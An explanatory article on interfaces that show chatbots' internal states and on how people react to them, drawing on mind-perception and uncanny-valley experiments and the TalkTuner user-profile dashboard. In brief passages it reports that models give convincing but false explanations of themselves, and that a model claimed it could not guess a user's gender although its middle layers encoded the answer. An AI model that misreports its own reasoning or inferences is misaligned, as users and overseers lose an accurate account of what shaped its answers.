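# How People React to Seeing Inside AI Systems: Unease, Anthropomorphism and Interface Design

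## What people see when an AI's internal states are shown

A chatbot normally shows its user only the finished reply. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model does an enormous number of calculations before each word appears. Researchers have found ways to turn some of the intermediate results into charts, percentages and words that people without technical training can read, and a few interfaces now show these beside the conversation. Some chatbots also display text that the model writes before its answer, often under a label such as "thinking".

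Seeing an AI's internal states can help people judge the system more accurately, but it can also make them uncomfortable or give them the impression that the software has a mind. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have studied parts of this. Few have directly measured unease at an AI's internal states, so many conclusions are inferred from related research on robots, explanations and ordinary chatbots.

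### One reply and four displays

Suppose a 34-year-old runner tells a chatbot her knee has hurt for a week and asks whether she can still run a half marathon on Sunday. The chatbot advises her to rest the knee and see a physiotherapist before she races. The advice is sensible, and she would probably not give it a second look. Suppose the interface also shows four panels next to the reply.

One panel shows a reasoning trace, a few grey lines of text that the model wrote before answering. The model wrote that the runner seems to be hoping for a yes, and that caution is still the better advice. Another panel shows a guess about her, "older adult, 71%". Next to that is a personality chart, on which the chatbot scores high for empathy and low for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The last panel lists words that software decoded from halfway through the model's computation: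 "injury", "doctor" and "liability". The word "liability" does not appear in the reply.

The runner may resent the guess about her age, like the chart, and wonder whether the chatbot was trying to avoid blame. Whether these reactions are justified depends on how each panel's contents were produced.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers. An activation is the list that one layer produces. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, an activation holds 5,120 numbers for each token. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this model to build TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that shows the user's presumed age, gender, education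 and social class.

Layers do not start afresh. In their survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write each layer of a standard model as a sum:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention mostly moves information from one place in the text to another, so the numbers for "Sunday" can reflect the sore knee mentioned earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and mostly transforms what is there or retrieves facts. An activation in the middle of the model is a running total of everything the earlier layers have added, which is a large part of why models can be inspected.

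Barez and colleagues report that a single number in an activation often responds to several concepts with no obvious connection, rather than to one concept such as knees. Researchers have had more success with directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers. A feature direction tracks a concept or trait, and reading it takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracked formality. An activation of (3, 4) would score 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, while an activation of (4, −3), whose numbers are similar in size, would score 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

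Researchers still disagree about how far this picture holds. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. Adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its behaviour in the expected way, but some concepts don't correspond well to any single direction. They also discuss the hypothesis that models store far more features than their activations have dimensions. If that is right, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a reading along one may pick up a little of other features. A gauge labelled "sycophancy" could then move slightly because a different feature is active.

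### What each panel reads

The guess about the runner's age comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and outputs a label. To build one, researchers collect text with known labels, run it through the model, save the activations, and find the weights that best separate one label from the rest. Chen and colleagues had no large set of real conversations with labelled users, so they used language models to generate between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. On conversations held back from training, their best probes were correct 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

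The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds that the model keeps a record of who it is talking to. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier on the same task using only counts of words and letter sequences, with no access to any language model. It scored 0.98 on age (the probe also scored 0.98), 0.92 on gender (0.94 for the probe), 0.97 on education (0.96) and 0.96 on socioeconomic status (0.97). Chen and colleagues' instruction for generating the conversations asked that each one reflect the user's attribute, so the clues were already in the wording. The probe shows that this information is still present in the activations. *How High Is 0.6?* adds that the model may still have a picture of its user, but these accuracies cannot settle whether it does.

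Chen and colleagues have better evidence than the probes' accuracy. They pushed the model's activations along directions taken from probes and asked GPT-4, another language model, to match the altered replies to the attribute they had pushed. With a second set of probes, trained for this purpose, GPT-4 succeeded on 93 to 100 per cent of the thirty questions for each attribute. So these directions can change what the chatbot writes. But neither this test nor the panel shows whether the runner's presumed age had any effect on the advice about her knee. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold information that its later layers never use.

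The personality chart works from feature directions without a trained classifier. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, found a direction for each of eight traits by contrasting activations from opposite kinds of behaviour, and scored a chatbot by how far its activation points along each one. They took the reading at the end of the system prompt, the instructions that configure a chatbot before anyone talks to it, so the chart predicts the chatbot's character. It would look the same if the runner had asked about tax, because it contains no information about this particular reply.

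The decoded words come from a different trick, and the simplest version of it is the logit lens. After the last layer, a language model has to turn its final activation into a choice of token. It does so by multiplying the activation by a large fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the same table to it:

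scores at layer ℓ = unembedding matrix × activation at layer ℓ

The result is roughly what the model would have predicted if the computation had stopped there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The lens may show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6, then rising through the later layers to first place at the end. The candidates tend to be diffuse in early layers and narrow with depth.

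But the table was made for the last layer. Middle layers may arrange their numbers differently, and then the lens returns words that only loosely fit what the layer is doing. Researchers have since built variants that correct for this. One is the J-lens from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It looks for the activity that makes the model more likely to say a given word at some later point. All of these lenses work token by token, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, a viewer who sees "photo" cannot know whether it stands for photographs or is the start of "photoperiodism". The runner's "liability" is ambiguous too. It means that one layer's activation scored high for that token, which could reflect a worry about lawsuits or the common phrase in which a bad knee is a liability.

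A reasoning trace is text that the model generates token by token, through the same final step that produces the reply, whereas the other displays are read from the model's activations. Experiments are needed to establish whether the trace matches the computation behind the answer. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because models often give convincing but false explanations when people ask them to explain themselves.

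### What the designer has already decided

| Display | What the software reads | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Text that the model generated | The heading, and how much of the text to show |
| Probe's guess | An activation, through a trained classifier | The categories, the training examples, the percentage |
| Trait score | An activation, along a constructed direction | The trait names, the ends of the scale, the colours |
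| Decoded words | An activation, through the model's own output step | The layer, and how many words to list |

The decoded words are the most direct view of the model's internals, because the logit lens doesn't require researchers to train a classifier or choose the vocabulary. They are also the easiest to misread, because they appear without context. The trace is the least direct but reads most smoothly, so viewers who assume that more fluent text is more direct will rank the panels in almost the reverse of the correct order.

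Designers determine much of what viewers see when an interface shows probes and trait scores. A probe can only assign the categories it was trained on. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary category for gender but dropped it when the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation, so their dashboard shows only male and female. They describe the percentage beside each guess as the chatbot's confidence, but it comes from the classifier they trained. The "71%" that the runner sees measures how strongly this classifier assigns her to a category its designers chose, so it is inaccurate to say "the chatbot is 71% sure".

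Karny and colleagues had to name both ends of each direction in their chart. They labelled the opposite of "sycophantic" as "honest" and the opposite of "hallucinatory" (given to making things up) as "truthful". An activation that points away from sycophancy therefore appears on screen as a wedge marked "honest", which is much higher praise than "not sycophantic". The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most extreme score the researchers obtained from prompts written to be extreme, so a score of 0.6 for "empathetic" does not mean that the chatbot will be empathetic six times in ten. Desirable traits appear in a green sector, harmful ones in red and the rest in grey. An avatar that the user has picked to represent the chatbot sits in the middle.

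*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) argued that AI systems need instruments just as cars need fuel gauges, and that a designer's main decision is which features to display. The essay appeared before anyone had built such a dashboard for a chatbot. It noted that people may not welcome some readings even when they are accurate. For example, a programmer might find a live estimate of her own skill reassuring or insulting. Viégas and Wattenberg preferred plain dials and lights to an avatar, because a mechanical-looking panel reminds people that they are dealing with a machine, while a drawing of a creature implies far more than the data support. They had run no user studies and called the argument untested.

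### Seeing a mind in the machine

That advice reflects a worry about anthropomorphism. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) define it as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents. Their theory tries to explain why people do this often but not always, using three psychological factors. The first is elicited agent knowledge, meaning that people reason about an unfamiliar thing by analogy with humans when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and understand what another agent does. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for company, and the theory predicts more anthropomorphism in people who lack a sense of connection to others.

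Epley and colleagues were not writing about language models, but their theory applies fairly easily to displays of internal states. It suggests that a display could both increase and reduce anthropomorphism. A heading that reads "thinking", or a wedge marked "empathetic", brings knowledge about people to mind and should increase it. But the same panel may also explain an odd reply, and someone who has a mechanical explanation has less need of a human one. Only an experiment can settle which effect is stronger, and the answer may well differ between a programmer debugging a tool and a lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot every evening.

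Attributing a mind to something means judging that it really can plan, reason, feel or sense. This is narrower than anthropomorphism. Someone who calls a printer stubborn is anthropomorphising it, but almost certainly does not believe that it has a will. The standard way of dividing up judgments about minds comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. Each survey asked respondents to compare thirteen characters, two at a time, on one of eighteen capacities, such as feeling pain. The characters included a baby, a chimpanzee, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet.

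Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters, and found two clusters. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency covers self-control, morality, memory and planning. A capacity's loading measures how closely it goes with a cluster, with a figure near 1 meaning a close link. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loads 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency.

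The capacities that load on both agency and experience matter more for AI displays. Thought loads 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience, and consciousness loads 0.69 and 0.71. Characters that people credited with thought also tended to be characters they credited with feeling, so the word "thinking" above a reasoning trace may suggest feeling as well as planning. The loadings describe thirteen characters, not chatbots, and other psychologists have since argued for three dimensions (body, heart and mind) instead of two. Still, the loadings give a reason to doubt that a designer can invite people to see agency in a machine and be sure they won't also see experience.

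Attributing a mind to something isn't always unpleasant, and people routinely do it with their dogs. The best-known account of when humanlike things become disturbing is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, up to a point just short of full likeness, where the warmth gives way to eeriness. This dip in warmth is the valley, and it ends only when the likeness is complete or close to it. Mori's examples were things people can see or touch, such as a prosthetic hand that looks real but feels cold when shaken. A percentage on a dashboard doesn't look or feel human, so the idea applies to displays of internals only if people also find it eerie when a machine seems nearly human on the inside.

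### Four reactions that need separate measures

Unease is discomfort, eeriness or a sense of intrusion, and researchers measure it by asking people about it or giving them a rating scale. Mind attribution is a belief about what the system is. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, which most studies measure with only one or two questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Calibration is the match between a person's judgment and a stated reference, such as how often the system's answers are right, so a questionnaire about feelings cannot measure it.

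People can become more comfortable with a chatbot and trust it more while judging its reliability less accurately. Suppose the chatbot gives sound advice on 70 out of 100 questions like the runner's, and she would guess 75 before seeing any panel. After she sees the personality chart, with its long green wedges for "empathetic" and "honest", she raises her guess to 90. She is comfortable and trusts the chatbot more, but her error has grown from 5 points to 20. Suppose instead that she sees only the chatbot's guess that she is an older adult. She finds it faintly creepy that the software is guessing at all, notices that it is wrong by decades, and lowers her estimate to 72. She is now only 2 points off, but because she is more uneasy and less trusting, the chart would score better in a study that measured only comfort and trust.

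The numbers are invented, but the same confusions occur in real studies. Some TalkTuner users were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them but still wanted to see it, so unease does not necessarily mean rejection either. Chen and colleagues also write that users calibrated their trust to the accuracy of these inferences, trusting the chatbot more when the inferences were right and often less after seeing stereotyped answers. This is calibration only in a loose sense, because a chatbot can infer a person's age correctly and still give terrible advice, and the study did not compare users' trust with the quality of the replies.

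In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, people who saw the personality chart reported more trust than people who did not, but the experiment did not test whether the chart made their judgments of the chatbot more accurate. Participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, which bears on calibration, but they made those predictions before any chart appeared. The predictions were also compared with the trait scores, not with anything the chatbot went on to say. Afterwards, the survey asked how well participants thought they could predict unintended behaviour, which measures confidence.

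In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) review older work on explaining AI decisions. They conclude that explanations can change people's experience, trust and understanding, but often do almost nothing to reduce over-reliance or improve how well trust is calibrated. Among the exceptions they cite, showing people the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens may narrow the gap between the model's confidence and theirs.

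## Experiments on why machines with minds make people uneasy

Since the early 2010s, psychologists have tested, mostly with robots, whether machines that seem to have minds make people uneasy. They usually describe the same machine differently to different groups and then ask how uneasy each group feels.

### A computer that feels and a computer that plans

Most early explanations of the uncanny valley focused on how robots look. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) suggested that looks matter because they prompt people to see a mind in the robot. They suggested that people are troubled by the robot's apparent experience (the capacity to feel) and much less by its agency (the capacity to plan and act).

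In the first experiment, 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched twelve seconds of video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, and others saw it only from behind, with its wiring exposed. Everyone rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They also rated whether the robot could feel pain or fear (experience) and whether it could plan its actions or control itself (agency). Unease averaged 1.77 among people who saw the face and 1.32 among those who saw the wiring. The face also raised ratings of experience, from 1.30 to 1.71, but not ratings of agency. People who rated Kaspar higher on experience tended to be more uneasy, but agency ratings did not predict unease.

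That last result is a correlation, and people who already felt uneasy may have been more likely to imagine that the robot could suffer. So Gray and Wegner ran a second experiment without a robot. Forty-five people, averaging 19 years old, read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". One version of the text described it as a normal computer, only much more powerful. Another added that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, while a third instead added that it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently. Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

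The remaining experiment tested whether a human who lacks part of a normal mind also makes people uneasy. Forty-four people saw a picture of a man and read a description of his mental capacities. Their unease averaged 1.88 when he was described as normal, 1.98 when he was described as unable to plan or make goals, and 2.88 when he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when either expectation is violated. They thought a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving for the same reason.

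The supercomputer result is so large that its size is hard to trust. Psychologists often measure the difference between two groups with Cohen's d, which is the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The published averages and spreads give a d above 4 for the feeling computer compared with the ordinary one, from only about fifteen people per version. The comparison with the planning computer was also not entirely fair, because hunger and fear are unpleasant, whereas most people would welcome self-control in a very powerful computer. A supercomputer that felt only contentment might have worried people much less.

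### The same conversation with four explanations

Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, had people watch a scene rather than read a description. Their 92 participants saw a virtual reality chat program in which two digital characters, a man and a woman, had a short, fairly ordinary conversation. According to the popular science site ZME Science, the characters complained about the hot weather, the woman said she was annoyed at having so little free time and at waiting for a late friend, and the man sympathised.

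Stein and Ohler showed every participant the same recording but described it in four different ways. They told half the participants that people controlled the characters, and the other half that computers did. Within each half, they told some that the characters were following a script and others that the characters were acting on their own. Participants found the scene significantly eerier when they believed they were watching autonomous artificial intelligences. Their ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked did not differ between groups, so appearance can't explain the result. Stein and Ohler called the effect an "uncanny valley of mind".

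The experiment shows that a short introduction can change how people feel about the same words and pictures. Changing the heading above the runner's reasoning trace from "thinking" to "text generated before the answer" could plausibly have a similar effect.

It is less clear which belief made the scene eerie, because the computers in the eerie version supposedly both sympathised with each other and acted without human direction. Participants may have assumed that an autonomous program feels sympathy while a scripted one only expresses it, which would support Gray and Wegner. But they may instead have disliked the thought of computers acting on their own, whether or not the computers felt anything.

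### Replications and a failure to replicate

Later experiments with written descriptions have mostly found the same pattern, though with smaller differences. *The uncanny of mind in a machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments in which people read about imagined robots. A robot that could feel seemed eerier than one that could plan and control itself. The planning robot in turn seemed eerier than a mindless robot that served only as a tool, a difference Gray and Wegner had not found with their computer. The effect was weaker when the robot worked in nursing, and giving the robot a gender did not change the effect.

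Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, calculated a d of 1.08 between the feeling robot and the tool from the Appel data, and used it to plan a larger study. They preregistered the hypotheses and exclusion rules for two experiments, which compared descriptions of a robot that could think and feel and a robot that only followed instructions. The robot with a mind was eerier both to 391 mostly young Germans (d = 0.98) and to 617 Americans sampled to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity (d = 0.74). If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.74 means that a randomly chosen reader of the first description would be more uneasy than a randomly chosen reader of the second about 70 per cent of the time. Because the robot could both think and feel, the experiments don't show which ability was responsible.

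Reactions varied a lot between people. In the German sample, people with little interest in technology rated the robot with a mind about 2 points eerier than the one without, on a seven-point scale. For people with a lot of interest, the gap was about 1 point. In both samples, the gap was also wider among people who already disliked robots. People's general tendency to anthropomorphise, for example by granting a car free will, did not reliably predict how eerie they found either robot. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that the users most inclined to see software as a person are also the ones it will disturb.

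A robot's appearance may also matter. In *More than appearance*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 80 participants each, varying a robot's appearance and mental capacity. People disliked robots with high mental ability more than robots with low ability, but only when the robots looked human rather than mechanical. If the same holds for software, a panel of plain dials would cause less unease than one with a humanlike avatar, although the supercomputer in the earlier experiment unsettled people without looking human.

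The clearest failure to replicate comes from an experiment in Ratajczyk's *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (2025), whose setting was closer to ordinary use. In it, 116 people had a spoken, game-like conversation with a character in virtual reality. The character looked like either a robot or a human, and participants believed that either an AI or another user controlled it. The robot-looking character was eerier, but whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or a person made no significant difference to eeriness. Emotional cues in the conversation didn't affect it either, which Ratajczyk presents as contradicting Gray and Wegner's predictions.

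This experiment compared an AI with a person, so it did not directly test a machine that feels against one that doesn't. Still, Stein and Ohler had found an effect with a similar contrast. Their participants watched two characters talk to each other, whereas Ratajczyk's played a game and so had other things to attend to than who or what controlled the avatar. Whether participants believed the character was an AI or a person did affect how much they liked it, and they preferred a robot-looking AI or a human-looking user to either mismatch.

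Together, these studies give good evidence that people feel uneasy when they read that a machine has feelings. The evidence that believing this disturbs them while they use a machine is much weaker.

### Robots that read the user

All of these machines had, or seemed to have, minds of their own. A display of internals can also reveal what the machine has inferred about the viewer, which may be unpleasant for different reasons. *Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reports two preregistered vignette experiments on robots that detect what people think or feel.

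Participants read about Ellix, a social robot with more than 100 sensors that observes people's eyes, faces, voices and posture. In one version, Ellix could detect what people think, such as what they want to do or whether they know the answer to a question. In another, it could detect what they feel, such as whether a question makes them anxious. A third version gave Ellix the same sensors but no ability to analyse people, and described it simply as a useful tool.

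Among the 335 participants in the first experiment, eeriness on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.01 for the thought detector, 3.37 for the emotion detector and 3.50 for the tool (d = 0.35 between the two detectors). The second experiment, with 536 participants, compared only the two detectors. Eeriness averaged 4.08 for the thought detector and 3.38 for the emotion detector (d = 0.37). The effect was modest and almost the same size in both experiments. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a random reader of the thought-detector text would be more uneasy than a random reader of the emotion-detector text about 60 per cent of the time.

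Machines that read thoughts disturb people more than machines that read emotions. This reverses the order for machines with minds of their own, where feeling disturbs people more than planning does. Grundke and colleagues (2022) suggest that most of us have learned to manage the emotions we show because other people read them all the time, but we have had no practice at hiding our thoughts because nobody else can read them. A machine that could read them would therefore take away control that we normally have. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not measure whether participants felt a loss of control.

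These results have some limits. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 39 people who had mixed up the two detectors, so the distinction evidently wasn't clear to everyone. They also didn't specify which thoughts or emotions the robot could detect, though people would presumably mind some discoveries much more than others. The tool robot watched people with the same sensors, so the experiment doesn't show how much unease came from being observed. It shows only how much the ability to interpret those observations added, which for emotions was apparently nothing.

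### Three explanations and what they predict for displays

Most participants in these studies read a paragraph or watched a recording, and none saw a real model's internal states. People who read a vignette learn outright that a machine feels, whereas people who see a display have to infer it. Gray and Wegner's participants rated the feeling supercomputer 4.53 out of 5 for experience because they had just read that it had feelings. Kaspar's face, which only suggested feelings, produced an experience rating of 1.71 and much less unease. A wedge marked "empathetic" is probably closer to the face than to the vignette, so the effects of displays may well be small.

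Which displays would cause unease depends on why machines with minds disturb people. Gray and Wegner argue that a machine that seems to feel is unsettling because it doesn't fit people's idea of a machine. If they are right, the runner should be uneasy about the "empathetic" wedge, or about a reasoning trace in which the model writes that it is worried for her. She should stay fairly calm about decoded words such as "injury", or a trace that only sets out a plan. The unease should also fade as people get used to software that talks about feelings. Gray and Wegner's experiment on the man without feelings suggests that a lonely person who has come to expect warmth from a companion chatbot might also find a panel containing only numbers eerie.

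Gray and Wegner's own data pose a difficulty for this account. They asked 28 people how well words for experience and agency characterised typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher on both, by about the same margin. If defying expectations about computers were enough to make a machine unsettling, the supercomputer that could plan should have been unsettling too. Gray and Wegner reply that people's gut expectations centre on feeling, even though their explicit judgments do not. That may be true, but they inferred those expectations from the unease they were trying to explain.

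Stein and Ohler instead propose that computers showing empathy or social understanding make people uneasy because people regard these abilities as especially human and feel that their distinctiveness is threatened. On this view, a trace that showed the model reasoning its way to a witty or original idea might be disturbing even if it didn't suggest any feelings. People who believe strongly that humans are unique should react most. Familiarity wouldn't necessarily reduce the unease, because each new ability could threaten human distinctiveness again. *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (Stein and MacDorman, 2024) extends the concern to simulated intelligence and creativity as well as emotion and empathy.

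Support for this explanation is mixed. In another of Ratajczyk's experiments, people met four characters in a virtual café, and those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the eeriest character, which looked moderately human, even eerier. This was only a correlation, and it did not hold for the other characters. However, the thought-detecting Ellix did not significantly raise participants' concerns about human identity, even though it had a power that no human has. Grundke and colleagues (2024) also expected religious people to react more strongly to a robot with a mind, since many monotheists believe that humans have a special place in creation, but religious belief did not significantly widen the gap in reactions to the two robots in either country.

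The remaining explanation is that the machine intrudes on the viewer. The software need not seem to have a mind, because a person can resent a conclusion about herself even from something she regards as a calculator. The runner should object to "older adult, 71%" but not to the personality chart, which is about the chatbot. She may object even more to the line in the trace about hoping for a yes, because anyone who meets her can see her age, but she never said what she was hoping for. This is the kind of inference that made the thought-detecting Ellix eerie. Some TalkTuner users felt this kind of discomfort about the software's guesses. If loss of control is the cause, letting people correct or delete the system's inferences should help. Grundke and colleagues (2022) advise developers to be open about what their systems can detect and to keep the results from third parties.

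Yin and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation less well. In their experiments, people did not dislike robots more for having greater mental ability when that ability was directed at reading other people's minds. However, these experiments measured dislike, while the Ellix studies measured eeriness, and a robot that understands other people in general may feel less threatening than one that can read your thoughts.

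All of these explanations could apply to a single line of text. When the runner reads that she "seems to be hoping for a yes", she may picture a mind that cares about her, notice a social skill that she thought only people had, and feel that the software has pried. If she then tells a researcher that the interface was creepy, the researcher won't know which reaction to address. Removing the word "thinking" might make her less likely to picture a mind, but it wouldn't change her feeling that the software has pried.

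### Crediting a model with feelings or with intelligence

Unease would matter less to a designer if it didn't change how people used the system. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied use of a language model instead of a robot. In their preregistered experiment, 410 people rated how capable a model was of consciousness and various other mental states. They then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing a model's advice. The experiment measured trust by whether people took the advice, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about trust.

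People who attributed more intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, to the model took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience, such as emotions, to it did so less often. The data also gave strong evidence that people who consider a model conscious do not rely on it more.

This goes against the common assumption in chatbot design that people trust software more when it seems more like a person. Earlier research gives that assumption some support, but "like a person" covers both intelligence and feeling, and in this experiment beliefs about the two were associated with opposite behaviour. However, Colombatto and colleagues measured people's existing beliefs rather than changing them. People who know a lot about language models might doubt that the models have feelings and might also have learned when their advice is useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show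 that hiding an "empathetic" score would make users take more advice.

Displays that imply different mental states may affect trust in different ways. A trace that shows careful reasoning could make people more willing to follow the reply, while a trace full of concern for the user could make them less willing. But the surveys on mind perception suggested that it may be hard for a display to imply one of these states without the other.

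## TalkTuner: seeing what a chatbot assumes about you

Some people who used a real chatbot that displayed its guesses about them reported discomfort much like the unease psychologists had found with imaginary robots. The idea for the display grew out of an exchange between ChatGPT and Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist and native Portuguese speaker, which Weaver recounts in *Inside the Black Box* (2025). Viégas asked in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event, and the chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. An English speaker would have missed the switch, because "you" has no gender in English. Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered what else chatbots assume about people when the grammar doesn't reveal it.

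### A model of the user and a model of the system

In their 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg used the term User Model for a network's representation of the person using it, and System Model for its representation of itself. They expected both to be worth displaying in almost any application. A User Model might contain facts such as age and nationality, but also opinions of the user. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told someone, "You have not been a good user", and Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that an internal judgment of the person had led to the sentence. They wanted dashboards to flag such judgments as a car flags low fuel. A System Model might indicate whether the system was writing fiction or fact. They avoided the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness, which they did not mean to claim.

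Their main reason for showing people the User Model was that a chatbot's advice may be sound but meant for someone else. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if her fashion tips were aimed at a teenager in Cleveland, and the stakes would be higher with medical or legal advice. They thought even an unreliable reading could help. For example, the cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes while it waits at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the software's picture of the road is imperfect. They suggested that designers ask whether a reading, such as the user's presumed gender, is true, necessary and kind before displaying it.

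Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, then built TalkTuner around age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Showing people how a machine assesses them on these attributes could easily be unkind. The team chose them because they influence decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and university places, and also wanted to find out how people would feel about seeing such sensitive assessments.

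### Reading the profile and changing it

TalkTuner places a panel to the left of an ordinary chat window. At first, every attribute is marked "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute and its percentage, and the user can open a menu to see the others. A user who disagrees can click an arrow to pin a category at 100 per cent or 0 per cent, then have the chatbot answer again. The runner with the sore knee could pin "adult" and see whether the advice changed.

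The reading and the pin use separate sets of probes. To produce the reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and a probe classifies the activation at the end of that sentence. The panel therefore shows what the model represents when prompted to describe the user, which may differ from what it represents while answering a question about a knee. The control probes, which supply the directions for pinning, were trained on activations at the end of the user's own message, where the reply begins.

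Both sets of probes did well on the generated conversations, but Chen and colleagues also tested them on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The reading probe identified gender with 85 per cent accuracy and the control probe with 70 per cent, where chance was 50. Chen and colleagues suspect that their training conversations didn't prepare the control probe for this kind of message. A user's gender may also be easier to detect after the software prompts the model about it, in which case the panel may exaggerate how much the model focuses on the user.

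Pinning changes the activations and leaves the text of the conversation alone:

activation after pinning = original activation + N × direction for the pinned category

In their tests, Chen and colleagues set N, the strength of the push, to 8 in ten of the model's layers and repeated the push until the reply was complete. As they pushed harder towards "upper class", the chatbot recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments.

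If a user asks the chatbot what it assumes about them, the answer may be misleading. When Chen and colleagues asked about the user's gender, the model declined to guess in 88 per cent of conversations, usually adding that it could not make assumptions. They examined one such refusal with the logit lens and found the correct gender in the middle layers, before the last two layers replaced it. Someone who had received that refusal might well find the panel unsettling.

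### Nineteen people and three interfaces

Chen and colleagues recruited 11 women and 8 men through advertisements. Sixteen of the 19 were students or researchers, all had a degree, and only two were over 35. Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a chatbot with the panel for another, and a chatbot with both the panel and the controls for the other. Participants thought aloud as they worked and gave a short interview at the end.

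| Reaction | Participants (out of 19) |
|---|---|
| Enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future | 11 |
| Linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the profile | 10 |
| Found the profile engaging or interesting | 9 |
| Expressed surprise that the profile existed and was accurate | 8 |
| Felt that the system had become more transparent | 7 |
| Worried about privacy | 7 |
| Said that seeing the profile can be uncomfortable, especially when it is wrong | 6 |
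| Compared the profile to the way people deal with one another | 6 |
| Called seeing the chatbot's inferences "uncomfortable" | 5 |

The counts come from remarks that three of the researchers sorted into themes. Nobody rated their unease on a scale, so the study can't show how strong it was. Five people called the inferences uncomfortable and six said the profile can be uncomfortable, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many people were in both groups, so the total could be anywhere from six to eleven. Some participants were predicting, reasonably, how others might feel, which doesn't mean that they felt uneasy themselves. One man imagined a user whose friends mock him for seeming feminine and who then gets the same message from a chatbot. Another participant thought that a poor person might dislike having to mark their own status as "low".

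The interviewers asked everyone directly whether anything on the dashboard raised privacy concerns, so it's perhaps surprising that only seven participants expressed any. Three of the seven mentioned targeted advertising. Some participants considered the four attributes too broad to be a threat.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' wish to see the profile in future averaged 6.11, and their wish to use the controls averaged 6.00. Enthusiasm for seeing the profile was widespread but not unanimous, since nineteen whole-number answers with that average can only have the reported standard deviation of 1.49 if at least one person chose 3 or lower. Participants were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard again than the plain chatbot, although people tend to rate new technology generously when they try it in front of a researcher.

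### Wrong about the person, right about the chatbot

After six turns of conversation, the panel correctly identified participants' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Chen and colleagues could not check socioeconomic status because they had not asked participants about it. Over all turns, including the early ones when the software had little information, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Real people's conversations were evidently much harder to classify than the generated ones, on which the same probes had scored at least 94 per cent.

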